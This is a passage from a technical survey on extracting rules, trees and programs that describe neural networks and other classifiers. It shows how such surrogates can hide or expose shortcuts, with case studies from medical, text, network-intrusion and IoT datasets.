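*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports a similar test with if-then rules. The method starts with 100 candidate rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining and randomly changing them. Rule sets score well if they give the same answers as the network. As in ECLAIRE, the rules that match an input vote on the answer, but here some votes count more than others.

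The experiments used three medical datasets. Each network was trained only on patients with values in the middle of the distribution, and the held-out patients had extreme values. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when the middle part made up 80% of the data. The last column is for rules evolved on random inputs labelled by the network instead of the original data.

| Patients | Network | Rules from real inputs | Rules from random inputs |
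|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, familiar | 100% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 75.9% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| Heart disease, familiar | 88.8% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 77.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| Diabetes, familiar | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Kodavanti and colleagues also trained on the middle 90% and 95%. In eight of the nine combinations, the network was more accurate on familiar patients than the rules from real inputs, but those rules were more accurate on extreme patients in seven. They conclude that the rules capture general principles instead of noise.

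That is useful to somebody who wants accurate rules but, as Zhou pointed out, a bad sign in rules meant to describe the network. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report how often the rules and the network agreed on the test patients, but because each task has only two possible answers, the possible range can be worked out from the accuracies. On familiar breast-cancer cases, the network was always right, so the rules agreed with it as often as they were right, 94.7% of the time. On extreme cases, the rules were right 15 percentage points more often than the network, so agreement was at most 85% and may have been as low as 67%.

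The rules probably do well on extreme patients partly because they are simple. EVOTER, the earlier system that NeuroRule extends, evolves rules from the true labels without any network. Its rules were right on 89.2% of the extreme breast-cancer cases, also far above the network's 75.9%.

In another experiment, the team rewarded rule sets for being short as well as for agreeing with the network. The average breast-cancer rule set shrank from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, and its accuracy on extreme cases was 92.5%. The network gets about 75% of these cases right, so a doctor who took such a rule set as a description of the network would overestimate the network's accuracy on them.

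### Do random inputs help?

If rules fail outside the data used to fit them, an obvious remedy is to fit them on a wider range of inputs. For the last column of the table, Kodavanti and colleagues generated as many inputs as there were real patients by drawing each feature at random from its original range.

The resulting rules were less accurate than those from real inputs on familiar patients in all nine combinations. On extreme patients, they were less accurate in eight and equally accurate in one. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves badly where it had little training data, and that the rules now reproduce this behaviour. If so, the rules may describe the network better in those regions despite predicting less well, but confirming this would require figures for how often the rules and the network agree (fidelity). On familiar breast-cancer cases, the network made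 no mistakes, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy, which fell from 94.7% to 92.7%.

Random inputs miss most of the region where real patients are. If each of 30 features is drawn independently and uniformly from its range, the chance that all 30 fall in the middle 80% of their ranges is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. Many of the other inputs are impossible. In the breast-cancer data, for example, independent draws can pair a tiny cell nucleus radius with a huge nucleus area. A short rule set that has to match the network on such inputs has fewer conditions left for matching it on real patients. The same can happen with TREPAN, the classic tree method.

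Random sampling can also miss the unfamiliar inputs that matter. With two types of bracket, only about one in 64,000 random 20-character strings is correctly nested, so random strings would almost never test deep nesting. Friedman and colleagues could test it because they generated deep strings on purpose. Random sampling therefore mostly replaces one gap in testing with another. It is more useful for networks that have to handle any string a user might type.

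Formal checking avoids sampling. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, to check symbolic descriptions of parts of a transformer. But these checks use a small network in place of the transformer part, and that network was trained on a finite set of examples. A proof about the small network doesn't show how well it matches the transformer on other inputs.

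### Rules for attention features

Researchers have also begun to write explicit rules for individual parts of language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) aims to describe when "features" in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, become active. The study finds these features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature.

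The simplest type is a skip-gram rule, such as "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". To find such rules, the team calculated two scores from the model's weights. One measures how strongly the current word attends to the earlier one, and the other measures how much the earlier word then promotes the output feature. They narrowed the candidates to 10,000 pairs per feature and ranked them. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers.

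Some features also need absence rules, which apply only when a certain word is missing. One feature becomes active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the word "twitter" appears. That word is a distractor: it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained a distractor, so a rule that ignores distractors can score well on ordinary text but fail where they are common. Other features depend on counts, such as how often "games" appears.

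The team took the test passages from the same web collection they had used to train the autoencoders for the heads' outputs, so the study did not test the rules on a different kind of text. Half were the passages that activated a feature most strongly, and the rest were random passages where it was inactive. The team acknowledges that this favours rules that fire too often, because random passages are seldom similar enough to the active ones to trigger a rule wrongly. In one experiment, the team altered passages by adding one to four copies of a distractor word to the start. The feature's activation fell as they added more copies, which supports the absence rules but does not show how the whole rule set performs on other kinds of text, such as legal documents.

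### Programs in place of attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used different data for fitting and testing. They showed a language model examples of an attention head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces the patterns. They then replaced heads in three language models with the best-matching programs and tested the modified models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning.

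Replacing as many as 30% to 40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy. But deleting the same heads had almost the same effect in two of the models, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate mostly attend to the first token, and removing them barely affects the model. A program can therefore pass this test without describing its head correctly, as long as it doesn't disrupt the model's predictions. Random programs of the wrong type did disrupt them. Replacing only 5% to 10% of heads with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 1,000%.

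The test also measured accuracy rather than agreement with the original model. Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers to many questions. A better test would use the new questions to compare each head's attention with its program's, and to compare the two models' answers one by one.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate whole transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror attention, and then remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output. This cut one program, which finds the most frequent character in a string, from more than 16 million lines to three. Another program, for brackets of one type nested up to four deep, compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

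The transformers were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. The team used inputs of up to 150 tokens both to extract each program and to test it, and counted a program as successful if it matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of the test inputs. The test therefore included inputs longer than any the transformer was trained on, but no longer than those used to extract the program.

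Some transformer could handle the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. Extraction worked for all eight tasks and nine of the languages, but it failed for every model that could not handle longer inputs. Short programs therefore seem to describe models that have learned a general method. A user who most needs to know how a model will fail on new inputs may get no program.

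### The same problem in larger models

Friedman and colleagues studied small transformers in 2023, but later studies have found similar gaps in much larger ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, the small sets of connections that researchers consider responsible for a task. They made several versions of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. A circuit scores 1 if it alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

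One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of task versions had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples that seem to use the same connections and finding a circuit for each group.

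Choosing a circuit by its score on the original data can even lead to the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method and finds cases where the more faithful one does worse on held-out examples. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit in such cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy by proving that adding, removing or swapping up to a set number of examples in the dataset does not change the chosen circuit. In experiments, these circuits also generalized better to unfamiliar data. The proof covers only small edits to the dataset, so the circuits still need to be tested on new kinds of input.

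## Decision trees that exposed shortcuts in traffic and text classifiers

The simplified transformers hid how the original models behave on unfamiliar data. But a surrogate can also expose a fault that high test scores conceal, if it matches the network and a reader can see what is wrong with its rules. The asthma rule exposed such a fault in the 1990s, although it came from a separate learner. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) extracted rules directly from published classifiers that inspect the data packets on a computer network, for example to spot attacks. Some classifiers had near-perfect scores because they had learned how researchers recorded the traffic.

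### How Trustee builds its tree

Their system, Trustee, needs only a model's answers, so it works on neural networks and other models alike. It goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on its training data and replace the true labels with the model's answers.
2. Draw a random 30% of these examples and split them into a training part and a testing part.
3. Grow a large decision tree on the training part and compare it with the model on the testing part.
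4. Add another copy of every example on which they disagreed. Later trees are then more likely to train on these examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to its top k branches, meaning the ones that handle the most examples. Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with k = 10.
7. Repeat the whole process ten times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.
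8. Write a trust report about the chosen tree.

For classifiers, they measure fidelity as an F1 score, treating the model's answers as the true labels. For models that output a number, they use R², calculated the same way as Eshbaugh's λ for house prices, so 1 is a perfect match.

Trustee builds its tree only from recorded traffic, whereas TREPAN also generates new inputs. Trustee's tree is therefore not fitted to impossible traffic, but it has also never been compared with the model on traffic unlike the recordings.

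Jacobs and colleagues tested some of these steps separately. Adding the disagreements back made the largest trees about 20% smaller and raised their fidelity by 2% to 3%, but had no effect on small trees. They also extracted 50 trees from one model without step 7. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of inputs, which is why Trustee compares several runs.

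The trust report shows how many examples follow each branch and which values each feature takes. It also shows what happens when someone removes the most important feature, retrains the model and extracts a new tree. If accuracy barely changes, the data probably contain several features that reveal the label. Because retraining produces a different model, this test reveals more about the data than about the original network. A very small tree can also indicate a shortcut, but it may only mean that the task is easy.

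### A VPN detector that learned file formats

One of the models was a one-dimensional convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a sequence. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session to detect traffic sent through a VPN, a service that encrypts traffic and routes it through another server. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both classes on the public ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset.

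Trustee's tree uses only three of the 784 bytes, yet it gave the same answer as the network on every test case. Its first question is whether byte 49 (counting from 0) is at most 17. The meaning of these bytes depends on the recording:

| Byte | Most VPN recordings | Non-VPN recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Part of the receiving device's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of a field for reassembling split packets | Part of the sending device's hardware address |
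| 49 | Protocol number | Part of the sending device's hardware address |

The tree relies on differences in recording format and machine addresses that have nothing to do with VPNs. All the non-VPN recordings include an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings do not. Without this header, the later fields move forward and byte 49 holds the protocol number. That number is 6 or 17 in this dataset, so nearly all VPN sessions pass the test. In the non-VPN recordings, byte 49 is an arbitrary part of an address and is usually larger. Two of the non-VPN machines had a value of 17 or less there, and the tree uses byte 43 to separate them from the VPN sessions.

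To check the rule, Jacobs and colleagues altered the VPN sessions so that certain bytes resembled those of random non-VPN sessions. They then ran the network again without retraining it.

| Altered bytes | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes did not change the network's score, although it would have made the network misclassify every VPN session if the network had worked like the tree. The tree therefore had perfect fidelity on the test set without describing how the network reached its answers. A missing header changes many bytes at once, so the network can still use all the others when the three that the tree needs are altered.

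Even the information at the start of each file distinguishes VPN from non-VPN sessions. In the two sessions that Jacobs and colleagues print, byte 23 is 1 for the non-VPN session and 101 for the VPN session. The standard meaning of 1 is that the recording has an Ethernet header, while 101 means that it starts directly with the IP packet.

The tree was still useful, because tracing its three bytes revealed the missing headers. The drop to 0.398 supports this diagnosis but may overstate the network's dependence on shortcuts, because the first 128 bytes also contain genuine information, such as packet lengths, and the altered sessions are unlike anything in the training data.

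### A Heartbleed detector that missed every new attack

Heartbleed is a bug that lets an attacker read a server's memory. The attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and the server fills the rest of its reply with data from memory. Heartbleed is one of 13 types of attack in CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of staged attacks. Several teams had reported precision and recall above 99% for every class on this dataset.

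Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each prediction. A random forest is not a neural network, but its combined votes are just as hard to follow. Because Heartbleed examples were extremely rare, the researchers balanced the classes and retrained the forest before extracting a tree. The full tree had 899 nodes. Pruning it to three branches showed that its first split, which tests whether the server's largest packet is longer than about 12,000 bytes, picked out every Heartbleed example.

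When they removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets separated the classes almost as well. In the recordings, the attacker had kept each connection open between messages, which made both values unusually high.

They then used the same tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, but closed each connection as soon as the server had leaked data, and the forest missed all of them.

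This result also casts doubt on the extracted rule. Closing the connection shortened the total waiting time, but the largest packets stayed about the same size. If they were still above the threshold, the tree would have caught the new attacks that the forest missed, and its fidelity, which was 0.99 on the original data, would have been close to zero on these attacks. The forest probably relied on timing, or on a combination of features, more than the tree's first question suggests.

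### An attack detector that recognised the lab's network

nPrintML, introduced in *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (2020), turns every bit of a packet's headers into a feature. The feature is 1 or 0 if the bit is present and −1 if it is missing. Software then searches for the best model automatically, so the result is not simply a neural network. Trustee's documentation identifies the model as an AutoGluon Tabular Predictor, named after the software that built it. For CIC-IDS-2017, it used 4,480 features from the first five packets of each connection. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1 score of 0.999.

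The top questions in the tree concern the packet's "time to live", a counter that stops packets from circulating forever. The sender sets the starting value, and each router subtracts 1. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the lab's network and the normal traffic came from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that started the counter at 64. The DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic, came from a Windows machine that started it at 128. The table shows why two bits are enough to tell these kinds of traffic apart, assuming that outside traffic crosses one router.

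| Sender | Counter on arrival | Bit worth 64 | Bit worth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, starting at 64 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside, starting at 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside, Linux | 63 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside, Windows | 127 | 1 | 1 |

The bit worth 32 shows whether the packet came from outside, and the bit worth 64 then separates the two attacking machines. On a real network, harmless traffic also comes from outside, so the rule would fail.

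Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most useful features and retrained the model. When only the bits for TCP options (optional connection settings) were left, the model's F1 score was still 0.990, so the dataset contained many other shortcuts.

They also tested the original model on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, labelled using alerts from Suricata, a conventional rule-based detector. The average F1 score fell to 0.282. The model labelled most of the traffic as normal and did not recognise any of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

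A campus differs from a lab in many ways, so the counter alone may not explain this. The results for port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points, are easier to explain. Most scans in nPrintML's training data had only one packet, and the model had learned to recognise them by the missing second packet. On the campus network, most scans had a second packet, and the model caught only 14% of them.

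### Trustee on neural intrusion detectors

Jacobs and colleagues also examined Kitsune, a detector that combines several autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. Kitsune trains on normal traffic and treats traffic it reproduces badly as suspicious. They tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. A decision tree with three branches matched Kitsune's scores with an R² of 0.94, using only counts of recent packets from the same sender.

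The recorded attack sent about six times as many packets per second as the normal traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's packets out over time, Kitsune's scores for them fell to the level of normal traffic. It is debatable whether relying on packet rate is a shortcut, because a flood of packets is a sign of some attacks. Jacobs and colleagues object that real Mirai traffic is unlikely to stand out so clearly.

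Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to Kitsune and three other deep-learning detectors. The table gives each tree's R² before and after pruning to ten branches. A negative value means the tree did worse than always predicting the detector's average output.

| Detector | Mirai: full tree | Mirai: pruned | CIC-IDS-2017: full tree | CIC-IDS-2017: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
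| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.929 | 0.53 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

Trustee was therefore of little use for HELAD and HorusEye. Even for Kitsune, Kumar and Thing's full tree for the Mirai data had 133,377 nodes and matched the model less closely than Jacobs and colleagues' tree, which had a fidelity of 0.99 before pruning. Jacobs and colleagues had used a balanced selection of packets, while Kumar and Thing used 30% of the original recording. The two trees also emphasised different features, with Kumar and Thing's relying on correlations between packet sizes as well as packet counts.

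Kumar and Thing compared the trees with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to individual predictions. The two methods conflicted on Kitsune and ENIDrift and agreed only on HorusEye. That agreement means little, because the HorusEye tree did not match the detector.

Spreading out the attack packets was a more informative test because it does not depend on a good tree. Kitsune's scores fell sharply, HorusEye's fell less, and HELAD's barely changed. The result for ENIDrift was unclear.

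*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that Trustee's trees agreed with an autoencoder detector on only 47% to 60% of traffic. But the trees were trained only on normal traffic and tested on attacks as well, so the tree learner had few examples of what the detector flags. Under the same conditions, SCD-Tree, a rule extractor designed for security, agreed with the detector on 93% to 95% of traffic.

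### Shortcuts planted in text

With a published classifier, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts it has learned. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, planted shortcuts in the training data so that they knew what their method should find. DISCO looks for phrases that push a text classifier towards one label regardless of the surrounding text:

1. Collect phrases that occur often in the training data. For one set of film reviews, they had to be four to ten words long and reach a minimum count of 20.
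2. Keep the phrases that are strongly associated with one of the classifier's answers.
3. Put each phrase into other pieces of text from the training data, choosing pieces for which the classifier is almost undecided.
4. If the classifier's average prediction for the label is now above 0.7, report the rule "if this phrase occurs, predict this label".

If every training review that mentions a book is positive, the classifier may learn that "this book" signals a positive review. Step 3 tests for this with neutral text such as "this book is on the table".

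Step 2 uses this score:

ln( P(label given phrase) / P(label) ) / −ln P(label and phrase together).

Suppose the classifier calls half of 1,000 reviews negative. A phrase that occurs in 200 reviews, all called negative, scores ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43. A phrase that occurs in only 20, again all negative, scores ln 2 / ln 50 = 0.18. Both phrases predict the classifier's answer perfectly, but the rarer one is more likely to fall below the cutoff.

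Step 3 addresses the weakness that the VPN tree revealed. A phrase can accompany an answer without causing it, and moving the phrase to new text helps to distinguish the two cases. This step removed 50 of 67 candidates on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, but only 3 of 130 on MultiRC, where the classifier judges answers to questions about a short text.

The test is not very strict, however. The classifier's prediction for the surrounding text is almost evenly split, so a phrase with only a modest effect may pass. The same phrase might make no difference in a strongly worded review. The combined text can also be garbled (one example begins "but n't most part he makes sure"), and a classifier may treat such text differently from ordinary sentences.

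To plant shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues added meaningless phrases to the start of training texts. On MultiRC, they mostly paired "one two three four" with the label "true" and "ten nine eight seven" with "false". They added phrases to either 20% or 80% of the examples, and each phrase matched its label either 60% or 90% of the time. They left the test set unchanged and counted how many of the planted phrases DISCO reported.

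The DISCO paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 100% on MultiRC. The detailed results are more qualified. DISCO found the planted phrases when they were both common and strongly tied to a label, except on SST-2. The abstract also reports that the shortcuts reduced performance by 18.8%, but the results section describes their effect on test performance as minimal.

A small effect would not be surprising, because the test texts did not contain the planted phrases. A classifier could depend on "one two three four" whenever it appears and still do well on texts that lack it. Adding the phrases to test texts with the opposite label would measure the damage more directly.

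A classifier doesn't always learn a planted shortcut, so DISCO may miss a phrase because the classifier doesn't use it. For example, a classifier may ignore a phrase that matches its label only 60% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how many of the other reported rules are wrong. The planted phrases were fixed strings of three or four words, the kind of pattern DISCO is built to find. DISCO would not detect that a classifier judges reviews by their length. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests with planted shortcuts for covering only extreme cases.

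### What a reader can miss

In both methods, people must decide whether a rule is a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues showed four machine-learning developers rules from unaltered datasets and asked which were bad reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely about the MultiRC rules, but their agreement on rules from one network trained on SST-2 was slightly worse than chance. Many of the SST-2 rules were very short, such as "if the text contains *n't*, predict negative". That is often a sensible guess, but it fails for "you can't go wrong with this film".

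Traffic rules take more specialised knowledge to judge. "Byte 49 is at most 17" looks meaningless until someone works out what the byte stands for in each kind of recording. The Heartbleed rule makes sense because the attack really does produce large replies, so an expert could easily have approved it. Only the new attacks showed that the forest did not generalise.

Pruning can also hide a shortcut that affects few examples. The original test data had 3 Heartbleed examples and about 680,000 of the most common attack. After balancing, each of the 14 classes made up about 7% of the data, and the same share followed the Heartbleed branch. Without balancing, that branch would have handled fewer than one example in 200,000, and pruning to the top three or even ten branches would almost certainly have removed it. Balancing protects only labelled classes, so pruning could still hide a shortcut for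 a rare group within a class, such as normal traffic from one unusual device.

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that finding no shortcut does not make a model trustworthy. They also warn that their few examples do not represent the field, because most published models are not fully reproducible and could not be examined this way.

### Changing the data or the detector

Once a tree has exposed a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to collect data without it, though this can remove only the shortcuts that someone notices. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes software that makes this easier. Researchers train a model, extract a tree with a tool such as Trustee, trace any suspicious rule to how they collected the data, and record new traffic under different conditions. In one example, they run both attackers and ordinary users on a campus network and on two commercial cloud services, so that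 the model can no longer tell them apart by location.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that tools like Trustee depend on the particular classifier and the method used to explain it. Their own tool, BiasSeeker, instead analyses the data, ranking packet fields by how strongly they are associated with the labels. An expert then decides which fields are suspicious. This can reveal a shortcut before anyone trains a model, but it does not show whether a given network uses it. To test that, Wang and colleagues hid or randomised the suspicious fields. On the ISCX VPN data, randomising addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of a neural network called NetMamba from 88.5% to 78.2%.

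The problem extends beyond the models Jacobs and colleagues examined. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 experiments in which they hid features from leading traffic classifiers, and found that design mistakes had led to overfitting. Most proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic from old datasets. Researchers still use the ISCX VPN dataset, although in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) found that on average 87% of its combinations of ports and protocol occur in only one application.

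Fu and colleagues built a detector, IDSForge, that avoids extraction. It uses a neural network to learn ranges of normal values, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and turns them into rules that run without the network. Traffic that matches no rule triggers an alert. Because the rules are the detector, an operator can edit a bad rule directly. IDSForge reached an F1 score of 99.65% on CIC-IDS-2017. But Trustee had exposed the shortcuts in that same dataset, and rules learned from it may still describe the lab where researchers recorded the traffic. Fu and colleagues list tests on large-scale real traffic as future work.

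## Datasets whose construction gives the answer away

Jacobs and colleagues started from a model's rules and traced them back to the recordings. An auditor can also start from the data files and look for signs of how people assembled them. This provenance check can show that a feature predicts the label only because of the file it came from.

### A zero spelled two ways

Edge-IIoTset is a popular dataset for training attack detectors for industrial devices connected to the internet. Its developers recorded normal and attack traffic on a test network with real sensors, and published scores on it are often above 99%. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) showed that a model can reach such scores by using a quirk in the files instead of detecting intrusions.

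Each row describes some traffic and has columns for the fields of many protocols, so most fields are empty in most rows. For example, many sensors send readings through a protocol called MQTT, which labels each message with a topic. Other traffic has no topic. The developers processed normal and attack traffic separately before joining the files. In several columns, an absent field became 0 in the normal files and 0.0 in the attack files.

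The instructions that come with the dataset tell users to treat seven columns as categories, which turns 0 and 0.0 into separate yes-or-no features even though they are the same number. Four of these columns, three from MQTT and one from DNS, then identify every attack perfectly in both the small version of the dataset (157,800 rows) and the large one (2,219,201 rows). The other three columns describe web requests, and there the pattern is partly reversed, with 0 appearing only in attack rows.

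Galal trained classifiers on the data but did not extract rules from them. An extractor would very likely return a rule such as "if the MQTT topic is 0.0, then attack". This rule would have perfect fidelity and accuracy on the test set, because the test rows come from the same files. In the small version, 95% of the normal rows also lack an MQTT topic, so a missing topic does not identify an attack, although a reader would probably, and understandably, take the rule to mean that it does.

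The rule might also include only one of the four columns even though the network used all four, just as Trustee's tree for the VPN detector included only some of the clues.

### How much a column gives away

Galal calls each distinct value in a column a token and measures what a column reveals in several ways:

- **Token purity.** A token is pure if it occurs with only one label.
- **Separation rate.** This is the share of rows whose token is pure.
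- **Single-column accuracy.** Fit a decision tree to one column, using 80% of the rows, and count how often it is right on the other 20%.
- **Normalised mutual information (NMI).** This measures how much the token reduces uncertainty about the label, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last measure uses entropy, which is 0 when every row has the same value and grows as the values become more varied. If a label Y has values with shares p, its entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p. Let H(Y | T) be the average entropy of the label among rows with the same token. Then:

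NMI = (H(Y) − H(Y | T)) / ((H(T) + H(Y)) / 2).

Galal doesn't print a formula, but this common version reproduces the published figures for the MQTT topic and connection columns.

Ten invented rows show what happens when someone replaces both spellings with a single word.

| Rows | Traffic | Topic as written | Topic after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Normal | 0 | absent |
| 4 | Normal | Temperature_and_Humidity | Temperature_and_Humidity |
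| 5–10 | Attack | 0.0 | absent |

Before the change, all three tokens are pure. Afterwards, "absent" covers three normal rows and six attacks, so only the sensor's name is pure. A tree trained only on this column now predicts "attack" for all nine "absent" rows and gets three wrong. The accuracy below is measured on the same ten rows used to fit the tree, to keep the example small.

| Measure | Before | After |
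|---|---|---|
| Pure tokens | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Separation rate | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Single-column accuracy | 10/10 = 1.0 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| NMI | 0.86 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.7 is barely better than always answering "attack", which scores 0.6.

No single measure is enough. A column of unique serial numbers has a separation rate of 1 because every token occurs only once, but it doesn't help a model classify new rows. The separation rate can also be too low. If just one attack row had the topic 0 and one normal row had 0.0, neither token would be pure, and this column's rate in the small version would fall from 1 to under 0.01, even though the column would still identify almost every attack.

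Accuracy can also miss a leak. Single-column accuracy for the three web columns was 0.846, the same as always predicting an attack, because attacks make up that share of the data. Yet the columns' pure tokens revealed the label for 19% to 40% of the rows.

A pure token may also be a good clue, since some attacks leave unique traces. Galal therefore counted the labels separately for each spelling of zero. Both spellings mean the field is absent, so if they appear with different labels, the difference must come from how someone wrote the file.

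### Scores after the correction

To measure the effect on classifiers, Galal compared the official instructions with a corrected procedure. It writes every missing field the same way and removes duplicate rows before splitting the data. It also replaces long web requests with properties such as their length, and drops any column that still separates the classes almost perfectly.

The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 for the small version. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so normal traffic counts as much as attacks even though it makes up only 15% of the rows. The last two models are neural networks that Galal tested separately.

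| Model | Accuracy, official | Accuracy, corrected | Macro-F1, official | Macro-F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9752 | 1.0000 | 0.9503 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9658 | 1.0000 | 0.9343 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.8993 | 1.0000 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.8742 | 1.0000 | 0.6995 |
| Convolutional network | 1.0000 | 0.9003 | 1.0000 | 0.7598 |
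| Deep layered network | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.9999 | 0.7848 |

Gradient boosting, the best of the six standard models, went from an accuracy of 1.0000 to a macro-F1 of 0.9503, a loss of about five points in macro-F1. The two neural networks lost more than 21 points on the same measure.

Five of the six standard models scored exactly 1.0000 in all 15 rounds of cross-validation, and the sixth, a small neural network, averaged 0.99998. Galal included naive Bayes as a check for leaked answers. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it should struggle with a task that depends on combinations of features. If it gets everything right, the features probably contain the answer.

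For comparison, always answering "attack" would give an accuracy of about 0.85 but a macro-F1 of only 0.46.

The spelling is the most likely cause of most of the drop. Duplicates made up only 0.52% of the small version, and a partial test suggested that the treatment of web requests mattered little. But Galal did not test all four corrections separately, so some of the drop may come from the others.

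Other common ways of turning categories into numbers leak just as much, because they also keep the two spellings apart. Galal suggests that nobody noticed the leak because pandas, a popular data-analysis library, can convert both spellings to the same number when it loads a file. This can only be part of the explanation, because if pandas had merged the spellings before encoding, the models would not have seen the leak either. Galal does not call any particular published result an artefact, because papers seldom describe their preprocessing in enough detail.

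### Leaving one device out

Galal then built a new dataset, AgriEdge, from the original recordings, reading every file the same way. It has about 1.28 million rows and records which device produced the normal traffic. In the seven columns from the first audit, the highest separation rate fell from 1 to 0.0288.

Four of the six models still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9988 on randomly chosen test rows. Balanced accuracy averages the share of normal rows and the share of attack rows that a model gets right, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In a harder test, Galal removed all of one device's normal traffic from the training data, then tested the models on that traffic and a fifth of the attacks.

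| Model | Soil moisture | Temperature and humidity | Modbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.9997 | 0.9121 | 0.8164 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9997 | 0.9385 | 0.7464 |
| Random forest | 0.9997 | 0.9118 | 0.5083 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9880 | 0.9106 | 0.4877 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.6153 | 0.6022 | 0.8068 |

The results for the other two sensors, water level and acidity, were almost the same as for soil moisture. Modbus is different because it is a protocol for controlling equipment such as irrigation pumps. The random forest's score of 0.5083 probably means it labelled nearly all normal Modbus traffic as an attack, since the attacks in the test were of kinds it had already seen. A rule extracted from this forest could have high fidelity and accuracy on the four sensors and still raise an alarm whenever the pump runs.

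The dataset has only one device of this type and Galal ran the test once, so it is unclear whether all control equipment would cause the same problem.

The low separation rate does not show that AgriEdge is free of leaks, because Galal reports it for only seven of the 49 features. The near-perfect scores on random test rows may also come from the split, which puts traffic from the same recording session in both the training and test data. Galal therefore treats those scores as an upper limit.

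### Facts stored in both directions

A similar accident had already distorted research on knowledge graphs. For years, most link-prediction models were tested on FB15k, taken from Freebase, and WN18, taken from WordNet. Both datasets contain many facts twice, once in each direction. For example, Freebase recorded James Ivory as the director of *A Room with a View* and separately recorded the film as one of his works. A random split often put one of the two facts in the training set and the other in the test set.

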